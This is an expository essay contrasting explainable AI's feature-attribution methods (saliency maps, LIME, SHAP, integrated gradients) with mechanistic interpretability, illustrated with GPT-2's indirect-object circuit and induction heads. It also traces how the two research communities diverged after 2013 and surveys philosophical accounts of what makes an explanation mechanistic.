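# Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability as separate research traditions

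## What each tradition calls an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability (MI) are two research traditions that study why neural networks produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than by a programmer. Someone can read every weight and still not know why the network rejected a loan application or ended a sentence with one name rather than another. XAI produces explanations of such outputs for people. Its largest technical strand is feature attribution, which gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score for its influence on one output. MI tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside the trained network.

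Researchers disagree about whether MI is part of XAI or a separate but related field. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) classify it as part of XAI. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) place it outside their subject. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give input attribution a two-paragraph section in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of MI that is well over a hundred pages long.

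### One sentence, two explanations

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test bed, continues with "Mary". A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely that token is to come next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this pattern and found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

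In feature attribution, an explanation gives each word of the prompt a score. The crudest way to compute the scores is erasure, which removes one word, runs the model again and records how far the output drops. The scores depend heavily on which output is measured. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, used the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". When "barking" is measured alone, the highest scores tend to go to the last word, "from", which mostly determines that a verb in "-ing" must follow. When they measured the difference between "barking" and "crying" instead, the high scores moved to "dog", and for "barking" against "walking" they moved to "stop". For the Mary sentence, too, it is useful to ask why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

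Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) computed contrastive scores of this kind for GPT-2 small on this task in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. They measured how high each method ranked the earlier "Mary", on a scale where always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. Erasure scored 0.865. A method that uses the size of the gradient (explained below) scored 0.86, but the closely related gradient × input scored 0.111, worse than the 0.245 for random scores. The word scores for a sentence therefore depend on the method used to compute them.

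Word scores can show more than which words are important, though. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) scored the words for their support of the wrong answer, "John". The first "John" received 22.2% of the total positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in that second slot received 23.9% for predicting itself, so something in the model evidently suppresses the second "John".

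An MI researcher would want to know what that something is, and would explain it with a diagram. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. An attention head is a small unit that lets one position in the text draw information from, or "attend to", earlier positions. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of these 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class of heads | What the heads do |
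|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Use that copied information to send the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | At the end of the prompt, read the signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
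| Negative Name Mover | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup Name Mover | Do the Name Movers' work when an experimenter disables the regular ones |

Put together, the heads find the names, drop the one that repeats and output the one that remains.

The diagram contains information that a row of word scores cannot. Chen and colleagues, who recovered much of the same structure by another method, found that S-Inhibition heads are the strongest influence on what the Name Movers look for (their "queries") but rank only tenth among influences on what the earlier words offer as a match (the "keys"). A single number per word or per head cannot record this difference. But Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from 15 templates, so a user cannot learn from their diagram how much "store" mattered in her sentence.

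### How feature attribution gets its scores

Gradient saliency is the oldest of the four standard methods. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew it as a heat map over an image, called a saliency map. For text, a word's score is the size of the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that represents the word. This score measures sensitivity, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, distinguish from salience, the amount a word contributes to the logit. Gradient × input approximates salience.

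*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, here the prompt with random words missing, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to those results, typically a weighted sum, giving the most influence to copies close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME only has to run the network and needs no gradient, so it works with any network, but the explanation depends on which copies the user treats as close.

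SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the model's output. Each word's score is the change it makes on joining a group of other words, averaged over all the orders in which the group could form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that within a class of additive scores only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. The thirteen words of the Mary prompt can form 8,192 groups, so the software approximates the scores for longer inputs. One common approximation, Kernel SHAP, reuses LIME's fitting step, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains. The user must also decide whether to replace a missing word with a blank, an average or a random substitute. According to Sarpong and Commey,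 this is often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

Integrated gradients scores each input feature by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image or an empty text, to the real input. The scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, derived the method from two axioms. If changing a single feature changes the prediction, that feature must get a nonzero score. Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, even if they compute it differently. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough in practice to keep the error within 5%, and the choice of baseline is an open research question.

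### What mechanistic interpretability works with

The word "feature" means a part of the input in feature attribution, but something the network represents internally in MI. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines it in the second sense as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors. Researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron may respond to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

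A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers credit with carrying out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues built theirs from attention heads, whereas earlier work on image models used features, such as edge detectors that feed a curve detector. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds under the heading of explainability.

Researchers find out which parts belong in a circuit by interfering with them. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers can run the model on the Mary sentence, insert one head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, and see whether the preference for "Mary" shrinks. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement that confines the change to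 chosen connections. They found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the output, three in favour of "Mary" and two against. The backup heads complicate such experiments because they compensate for the regular Name Movers once those are removed, which hides part of the damage.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations without intervening on them. Zhao and colleagues describe probes that recovered the state of the board from the activations of a model that plays Othello. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only once someone has intervened on what the probe found.

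A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to represent a model's activations using a few active units from a large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) applied SAEs to the Mary sentence and found a detail that the work on heads had missed. When the prompt begins "When John and Mary", the Name Movers find "Mary" using a unit that marks a name following "and". When the names are reversed, that unit marks "John", so the model can't use it to find "Mary".

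### Where the usual contrasts leak

Scope does not separate the two traditions well, although textbook accounts call attribution local, meaning it explains one prediction, and MI global, meaning it explains the model. Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed explaining a whole model through a selection of representative predictions, and Simonyan and colleagues published, alongside their saliency maps, a technique that generates an image typical of an entire class. In MI, a circuit covers only one behaviour of a model. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for discovering circuits explain the choice of a single token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) narrows the scope further, to circuits for individual prompts.

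Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also distinguish model-agnostic methods, which work on any model, from model-specific methods, which are made for one architecture, and they class MI as model-specific. LIME and Kernel SHAP are model-agnostic. Integrated gradients fits that label less well because it needs a differentiable network, and Tree SHAP works only on decision trees. Ablation and SAEs are not limited to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, although a given circuit is specific to the model in which someone found it.

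The remaining contrast is between black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which open the network. It is the most useful of the three, but it doesn't separate the traditions cleanly either. A gradient already passes through every layer on its way back to the input, and the calculation can stop at any of them. Geva and colleagues ran gradient × input layer by layer inside GPT-2, and *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) scored attention heads with gradients on the same two-names task. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the MI technique of attribution patching is gradient × input under a new name. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents input attribution and component attribution (scores for heads, neurons or layers) as two ways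 to locate the source of a prediction. Researchers were also combining the two approaches before the traditions divided. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered up parts of images to see which ones mattered and also visualised what excites the network's internal units.

A firmer difference is whether an explanation should depend on a network's internals. The second axiom of integrated gradients requires identical explanations for two networks that give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. In MI, an explanation should show how the two computations differ.

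### What the explanations are for

The two traditions overlap more in their stated aims than in what they produce. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote about trust, asking whether to act on a prediction, which of two models to choose and how to repair an untrustworthy classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to debug networks, extract rules from them and help users engage with them. Wang and colleagues hoped to predict how models behave on unfamiliar inputs and fix their errors, and they cited the argument that safe deployment depends on interpretability. Bereska and Gavves put safety first, by which they meant keeping advanced systems in line with human values and avoiding catastrophe. They credited attribution with helping in more everyday tasks, namely validating decisions, supporting compliance and detecting bias.

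Both traditions list finding errors as a goal. "Trust" and "safety" are also more similar than they sound, since both mean having good grounds for relying on a system, though they differ in who relies on it and how much can go wrong. Scientific curiosity, which Barez and colleagues name as a separate motive, is not unique to mechanistic interpretability. Zeiler and Fergus complained in 2013 that without an understanding of why image networks work, improving them was trial and error. Barez and colleagues concede that researchers have largely left untested the assumption that any of this understanding makes models safer.

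### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. A heat map centred on a dog's face is a plausible explanation of the label "dog". If the network relied on the grass behind the dog, the map is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more misleading.

The scores that Ferrando and colleagues reported for the Mary task are closer to plausibility, because they measure agreement with the word a linguist would pick. Taken alone, the 0.111 for gradient × input could mean that the method fails or that the model makes little use of "Mary". The second reading looks unlikely only because Wang and colleagues separately found heads inside the model that attend strongly to "Mary" and copy it. Chen and colleagues used a test that doesn't require an expected answer. They blanked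 out the words of 300 ordinary sentences in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and compared how fast the model's prediction collapsed. Removing the highest-scored words first made it collapse faster in every sentence with their scores, compared with 49% of sentences with random scores.

MI researchers are equally at risk of accepting an explanation because it looks convincing. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) used integrated gradients to label parts of a model and chose one variant because its results looked "more plausible", though it warns readers to treat the scores with caution. Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed on the Mary task that patching a direction in the activations can change the output as the researcher predicted, but through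 a pathway the model does not normally use.

Circuit researchers also use the word "faithfulness" more narrowly. For Wang and colleagues, a circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does. A circuit could pass that test while including idle heads or omitting the backup heads, so they also required it to contain every part the model uses for the task and no irrelevant parts. Their 26-head circuit did better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it still failed the hardest test.

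## How the two traditions came apart

The techniques that each tradition now treats as its own appeared together in 2013, in research on convolutional networks, which then dominated image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus published *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* in November, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman followed in December with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Neither group treated scoring pixels and inspecting a network's internal units as separate projects.

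### Gradient saliency in 2013

Simonyan and colleagues justified the saliency map by starting from a linear model. If a network's score for the class "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the gradient of the score at that image. A colour image has three weights per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the map shows the largest absolute value of the three. The map therefore measures how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the score.

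Simonyan and colleagues noted that the same gradient calculation could visualise a unit in any layer, not only the final class score. Zeiler and Fergus had already visualised internal units with a technique called a deconvolutional network, and Simonyan and colleagues showed that this technique matches the gradient at every type of layer they considered except the one that sets negative values to zero.

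Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in a contest in locating objects in photographs, drawing a box around the region that each map highlighted. Their error rate was 46.4%, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was trained on the locations of objects, had an error rate of 29.9%. The score measured how well the boxes matched those drawn by people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so they extended the region to neighbouring areas of similar colour before drawing their box.

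### DARPA and the word "explainable"

Researchers had used the term "explainable AI" since at least 2004, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, later popularised it. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals dated 10 August, described the intended user of the explanations as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst choosing which of the system's alerts to investigate. Later that month, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) added that this user would be an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning. The funded research began in May 2017 and was to run for four years.

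David Gunning, who managed the programme, later wrote with Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted explanations that people could use, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explanation. They noted that the rule-based AI systems of earlier decades could print a trace of every step in their reasoning, but users still found them hard to understand. Gunning and Aha concluded that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Much of MI tries to recover this kind of step-by-step trace.

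This view of explanation determined how DARPA wanted the work judged. Gunning and Aha thought an automatic measure would be convenient but insisted on experiments with people. Participants would do a task with a system that gave explanations, with the same system giving only partial explanations or none, and with a conventional system. The experimenters would measure whether the explanations satisfied the participants, helped them do the task, gave them an accurate idea of how the system behaved, and led them to trust it when they should.

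The programme covered much more than feature attribution. DARPA suggested three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable representations, building models that are interpretable from the start, and fitting a simple model to the behaviour of a black box, with LIME as the example. It cited Zeiler and Fergus's work on the layers of convolutional networks under the first strategy. One of the eleven development teams, led by Charles River Analytics, looked inside networks for representations of concepts that a user had named. It then added and removed those concepts experimentally and built a causal model of their effects. People might well have called this work mechanistic if a different community had published it a few years later.

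The vocabulary of the field changed at about the same time. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) report in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, an article from the French data protection authority, that terms such as "explainable AI" spread suddenly from 2016 and gradually displaced "interpretability". They connect the change to DARPA's programme, which they date to 2015. DARPA drew up the programme that year but did not issue the call until August 2016, and the research came later still, so any influence on the papers of 2016 must have come from the announcement rather than from results. Demand also came from European data protection law, which Berkouk and colleagues found researchers citing as a motive as early as 2017.

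### Doubts about saliency and the Circuits thread

While DARPA was funding explanations for users, confidence in the most popular kind of explanation was falling. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", lists seven critical papers published between 2016 and 2020. Their subjects range from the effect of noise on explanations of neural networks to attacks that fool LIME and SHAP. One, from 2018, introduced tests that run saliency methods on networks with random weights.

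Chris Olah, who coined "mechanistic interpretability", has since said that he chose the term because of these doubts. In social media posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalled that many of his colleagues at Google Brain, an AI research group, were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah blamed saliency maps for this opinion, and he wanted a word to persuade such people to give his own work "a second look". He said his goal was to understand how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

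This recollection dates from several years after the event, though part of it has earlier support. Olah (2023) told an audience the story of the blunt colleague in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, but he did not mention saliency maps. They were not the stated target when the new research programme began, either. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, on 10 March 2020, by which time Olah was at OpenAI. The essay uses the word "mechanistic" only in a closing note about who did what. It contrasts the Circuits work with other interpretability research by scale. Most researchers, it argues, sought simple explanations of an entire network's behaviour, whereas the Circuits researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours on individual neurons and the connections between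 them.

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: networks are built from meaningful features, weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their most detailed evidence concerned neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. They generated images that excite these neurons most strongly, collected photographs that excite them, drew artificial curves at different angles, and rotated photographs to see whether one neuron stopped responding as its neighbour began. They also examined how earlier neurons feed into the curve detectors and how later neurons use them. When they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, it behaved much like the original. They admitted that they had only anecdotal evidence for the third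 claim.

*Zoom In* also proposed a standard of evidence, which matters more for the later history than the word "mechanistic" does. Olah and colleagues thought the field had no shared way to evaluate an explanation. Researchers from deep learning wanted benchmarks, and researchers from human-computer interaction wanted user studies, which DARPA had chosen. The essay recommended following natural science instead, by making claims about a network that an experiment could refute. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. By this standard, an explanation can be correct even if no user finds it helpful. The drawback, as they acknowledged, is that claims about small circuits cover very little of what a network does.

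Despite this break, researchers in the two traditions were still in contact. Olah had first presented these ideas in 2019 as a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation for explainable AI.

### From images to language

In 2021 Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI to found the AI company Anthropic. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, recalls that the founders made MI a central part of the company's direction and shifted its focus from images to language. Their new series, the Transformer Circuits thread, began in December 2021. Its first report defined MI as reverse-engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify this as the first explicit definition of MI. In his 2023 talk, Olah extended the comparison, likening a network's weights to the compiled program, its activations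 to the program's state while running, and its features to variables. Training produces no equivalent of the source code.

In March 2022 the group published its report on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence "ABABA", a model with induction heads will predict "B". One head first copies information about each token to the token after it, so every "B" carries a record that "A" came before it. At the final "A", a second head finds a token with that record, which is an earlier "B", and copies it to the output. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the project at Anthropic, said on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that the team found the circuit in small two-layer models and then in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. According to Olah, most of a model's induction heads form during a short period of training, which shows up as a bump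 in the curve that tracks the model's errors.

The group was no more willing to rely on conventional measures after it changed subjects. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread conceded that summary statistics are easy to defend, because presenting data in a familiar format always looks like science. But it argued that in a young field nobody yet knows which statistics to use, and that the numbers can hide the complexity researchers are trying to study.

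But many computational linguists were already studying the internals of language models. They had published analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks since about 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. By then these researchers had traced grammar to particular attention heads and used probes to extract linguistic information from a model's layers. They had also debated at length whether attention patterns explain anything and whether a correlation inside a model is evidence of a cause.

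Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that MI was new in computer vision but continued existing work in language. They still credit the induction heads report with a real advance, because earlier studies had described individual attention heads that behave predictably, while the report explained how pairs of heads work together.

### Why the newcomers did not meet NLP interpretability

The two groups published in different places. Until mid-2023, most MI research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated in Discord and Slack groups and at invitation-only workshops. Someone who followed ACL conferences could easily miss all of it. According to the timeline in Saphra and Wiegreffe's November 2024 talk slides, the first work to describe itself as MI at an academic conference appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The study of the Mary and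 John circuit appeared there the same year.

Some researchers had a principled reason to avoid journals, because they feared that understanding models better would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. Nanda called this "a pretty valid concern" on AXRP and said it was the most likely way his work could do more harm than good. As an example, he cited a paper proposing a rival to the transformer. The rival's designers had compared their system with induction heads and may have taken inspiration from them. Nanda was relaxed about publishing work on small models but much more cautious about work that could improve the largest ones.

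Many of the newcomers also came from outside computational linguistics, or from outside machine learning altogether. They joined because they believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. From 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains people for AI safety research, was an important way into the field. Funders with the same concerns, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, provided money. A new researcher could therefore find a supervisor, a grant and an audience without taking part in ACL conferences. Popular reading guides to MI made this even easier, because they often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

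NLP interpretability was also hard for outsiders to find. In 2020, machine learning researchers still tended to treat vision as the core of their subject and language as an application. The ACL's rules on circulating papers before review discouraged MI researchers from submitting, until the association changed those rules. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the ignorance was mutual: MI researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many did not know the forums existed.

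### The complaints of 2023 and the rapprochement

When MI researchers began to publish at conferences, researchers who already worked on interpretability objected publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations but regretted that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas said it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in another piece of research had already been published, and called the omission of that earlier work "not atypical". Michael Saxon blamed researchers who do not engage with the ACL literature, but also the ACL policies that made it harder for young researchers to publicise their work.

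These are social media posts, and both of the historians who collected them come from the community that felt ignored. The posts show that several people were annoyed, but not how common the fault was. An easier case to check is a widely read 2022 guide in which Nanda traced activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in GPT models, although two groups had used the technique in 2020. Nanda also counted activation patching as MI, but not the paper he credited for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that methods no longer determined what counted as MI.

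There was resentment on the MI side too. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others, writes of "substantial cultural resistance in academia" to MI. He also repeats, as hearsay, that organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, rejected a popular MI workshop on what seemed to be pretexts. His company has an interest in the field's reputation. His short history of MI starts with vision research in 2014 and moves straight to Anthropic's work on language, without mentioning saliency maps or BlackboxNLP. He acknowledges in a footnote that people had long tried to explain why networks behave as they do, but he argues that Olah was unusual in trying to understand everything inside them.

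Efforts at reconciliation started in the same year as the complaints. Belinkov publicly invited MI researchers to submit to ACL conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion on MI in December 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community had become interested in conferences but not yet in the specialist NLP ones. In 2024 ICML hosted its first MI workshop, and researchers in New England started a workshop series of their own. Both included established NLP interpretability researchers. Many of those researchers also began to call their own work mechanistic, for which Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons, including that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. Still, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in slides from November 2024 that MI researchers "rarely attend" BlackboxNLP or the ACL conferences despite the invitations.

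### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Because of this history, "mechanistic" now has at least four meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe class two as technical and two as cultural. The table applies all four to the work on induction heads and, for comparison, to a saliency map that scores each of the five letters in "ABABA" for its influence on the prediction "B".

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | Induction heads | Saliency map of "ABABA" |
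|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the model | Yes: the heads are internal steps that help cause the prediction "B" | No: it scores only the input |
| Broad technical: describes anything inside the model | Yes, and a mere description of what the heads attend to would be enough | No, although the gradient passes through the internals |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the MI community | Yes: Anthropic's team did the work | Only if someone from that community made it |
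| Broad cultural: any research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes |

Induction heads count as mechanistic in every sense of the word, which helps to explain why people can use it for years without noticing that they disagree about its meaning. But a linguist's probe for grammar is mechanistic in the broad technical sense and not the narrow one, because it finds only correlations. If the same linguist had discovered induction heads and tested them by intervention, the work would have met both technical definitions but not the narrow cultural one.

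Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because the circuit shows how the model finds the earlier "B" but not how it detects that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern of two tokens, or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Few researchers have adopted this definition, partly because it would exclude most of the early work that gave MI its name.

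### How far this history applies to attribution

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the separation of NLP interpretability and MI a historical accident, in which the newcomers did not know about the researchers already working there. Feature attribution has a small and rather different part in their account. Ignorance cannot explain the original break with attribution, because Olah worked among people who knew saliency maps well and thought little of them. By his own account, he chose a new word to keep his research from sharing the maps' reputation.

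The charge of rediscovery is also weaker here. The 2023 complaints were about probing and other studies of a model's internals. NLP researchers had occasionally borrowed saliency methods from computer vision since 2016, but these were never their main tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that circuit analysis was new in vision, where attribution was the dominant approach. MI researchers have since returned to gradient-based attribution as a tool, and Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as evidence that the community has given up its founding distinction.

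Their account of forums, training programmes and funders probably also applies to attribution from 2021 onwards, since someone who entered MI through an AI safety programme had no more reason to read the XAI literature than to attend BlackboxNLP. This is an inference, because their evidence covers only language researchers. The reconciliation was similarly limited, as the panels and workshops brought MI together with NLP interpretability rather than with the user studies that DARPA had funded. A few people did cross over from attribution, including Kayo Yin, who helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop. Two years earlier, Yin and Graham Neubig had devised the contrastive word scores for "Can you stop the dog from".

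## The view that the two answer different questions

Although the division between XAI and MI began by accident, philosophers have defended it as sensible, arguing that XAI researchers study what influenced a particular output, while MI researchers study how the network works. On this view, no number of findings about particular outputs would explain how the network works.

### Single outputs and whole systems

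In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe XAI's usual approach as divide and conquer. Researchers develop a range of explanation methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match a method to each situation. Kästner and Crook think this works well for many purposes. LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations can tell a rejected loan applicant what change to her application would have got it approved. But neither method shows how the network turns inputs into outputs, so neither lets anyone predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

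Safety depends on such predictions because developers cannot test every possible input. Kästner and Crook add that the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to understand those systems' capacities and limitations. They take this understanding to require detailed knowledge of how the trained system is organised. Their interpretation goes beyond the wording they quote, which a thorough record of tests might also satisfy.

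Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An airport scanner with the same weakness might miss a weapon. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted CLIP's mistake. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers found the reason inside the model, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This let them predict how CLIP would react to other labels.

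The example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. A security officer who saw the map highlight the label would already have good reason to distrust the scanner. The neurons show that the problem extends to other labels, but an engineer could also find this by trying a few more. MI has a clearer advantage when nobody would think to run the test.

Kästner and Crook want "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. Many explanations that textbooks class as global capture much less. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows how a model's average output changes as one input varies. It describes the whole model but does not show how the parts work together.

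Their remedy is to study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the network (localisation) and rebuild the behaviour from those parts (recomposition). Marcin Rabiza recommends the same three steps in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024).

Kästner and Crook's model case is the work by Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm is simple. Edge detectors feed neurons that detect lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors. The researchers used artificial images to rule out the rival explanation that the curve detectors recognise a few particular curved objects rather than curves in general. The detectors responded to a curve whatever its colour or fill.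 Kästner and Crook are most impressed by the hand-built version of the circuit, which they consider a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

They think MI is distinctive because its researchers coordinate many methods and keep revising their hypotheses in light of the results, not because it has special methods of its own. Someone who applies several XAI methods independently often ends up with unconnected facts. Each method also detects only one kind of information, just as an EEG measures the brain's electrical activity but not its structure.

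By this standard, MI has delivered much less than its defenders hope. The curve circuit explains one function in the early layers of one network, and a library of such circuits could become another case of divide and conquer. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur within a network and probably across networks, so each discovery should make later ones easier. They add that researchers can automate some of the work. They admit that MI takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They also present MI as a distinctive approach within XAI and expect the two kinds of research to help each other. Their argument therefore justifies pursuing both research strategies, but not necessarily treating them as separate fields.

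### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a sharper distinction by defining MI as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network alone. A chatbot also includes a procedure for choosing tokens from the network's output and perhaps tools such as a search engine. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, whereas an epistemic one may use convenient fictions to help people understand or predict it.

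A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations that cite a correlation, a purpose or a general law. For example, saying that the heart exists to pump blood gives its purpose but doesn't explain how it pumps. They do not define "falsifiable" separately, but it usually means that some possible observation could show the explanation to be wrong.

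Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not grade individual methods against the definition. Applied to four common kinds of explanation, it gives mixed results.

| Explanation | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | Yes, if they explain the network's own output | No | No | Only through predictions based on the scores |
| A probe without interventions | Yes | Not shown | No | Yes |
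| An SAE feature | Yes | Disputed | Not on its own | Yes, if its label predicts when it is active |
| The circuit for the Mary sentence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A small example shows why SHAP fails two of the conditions. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a review contains "awful" or "dreadful" and 0 if it contains neither. For a review with both words, whichever word is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each word a score of ½. The network need not contain anything that corresponds to that ½. One network might take the larger of two signals, and another might add them and subtract their product, but SHAP would give both the same scores. The ½ itself follows from the definition of the Shapley value, so no experiment can refute it. The prediction that removing "awful" will lower the output by half is testable, and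 it is false here because removing one word changes nothing.

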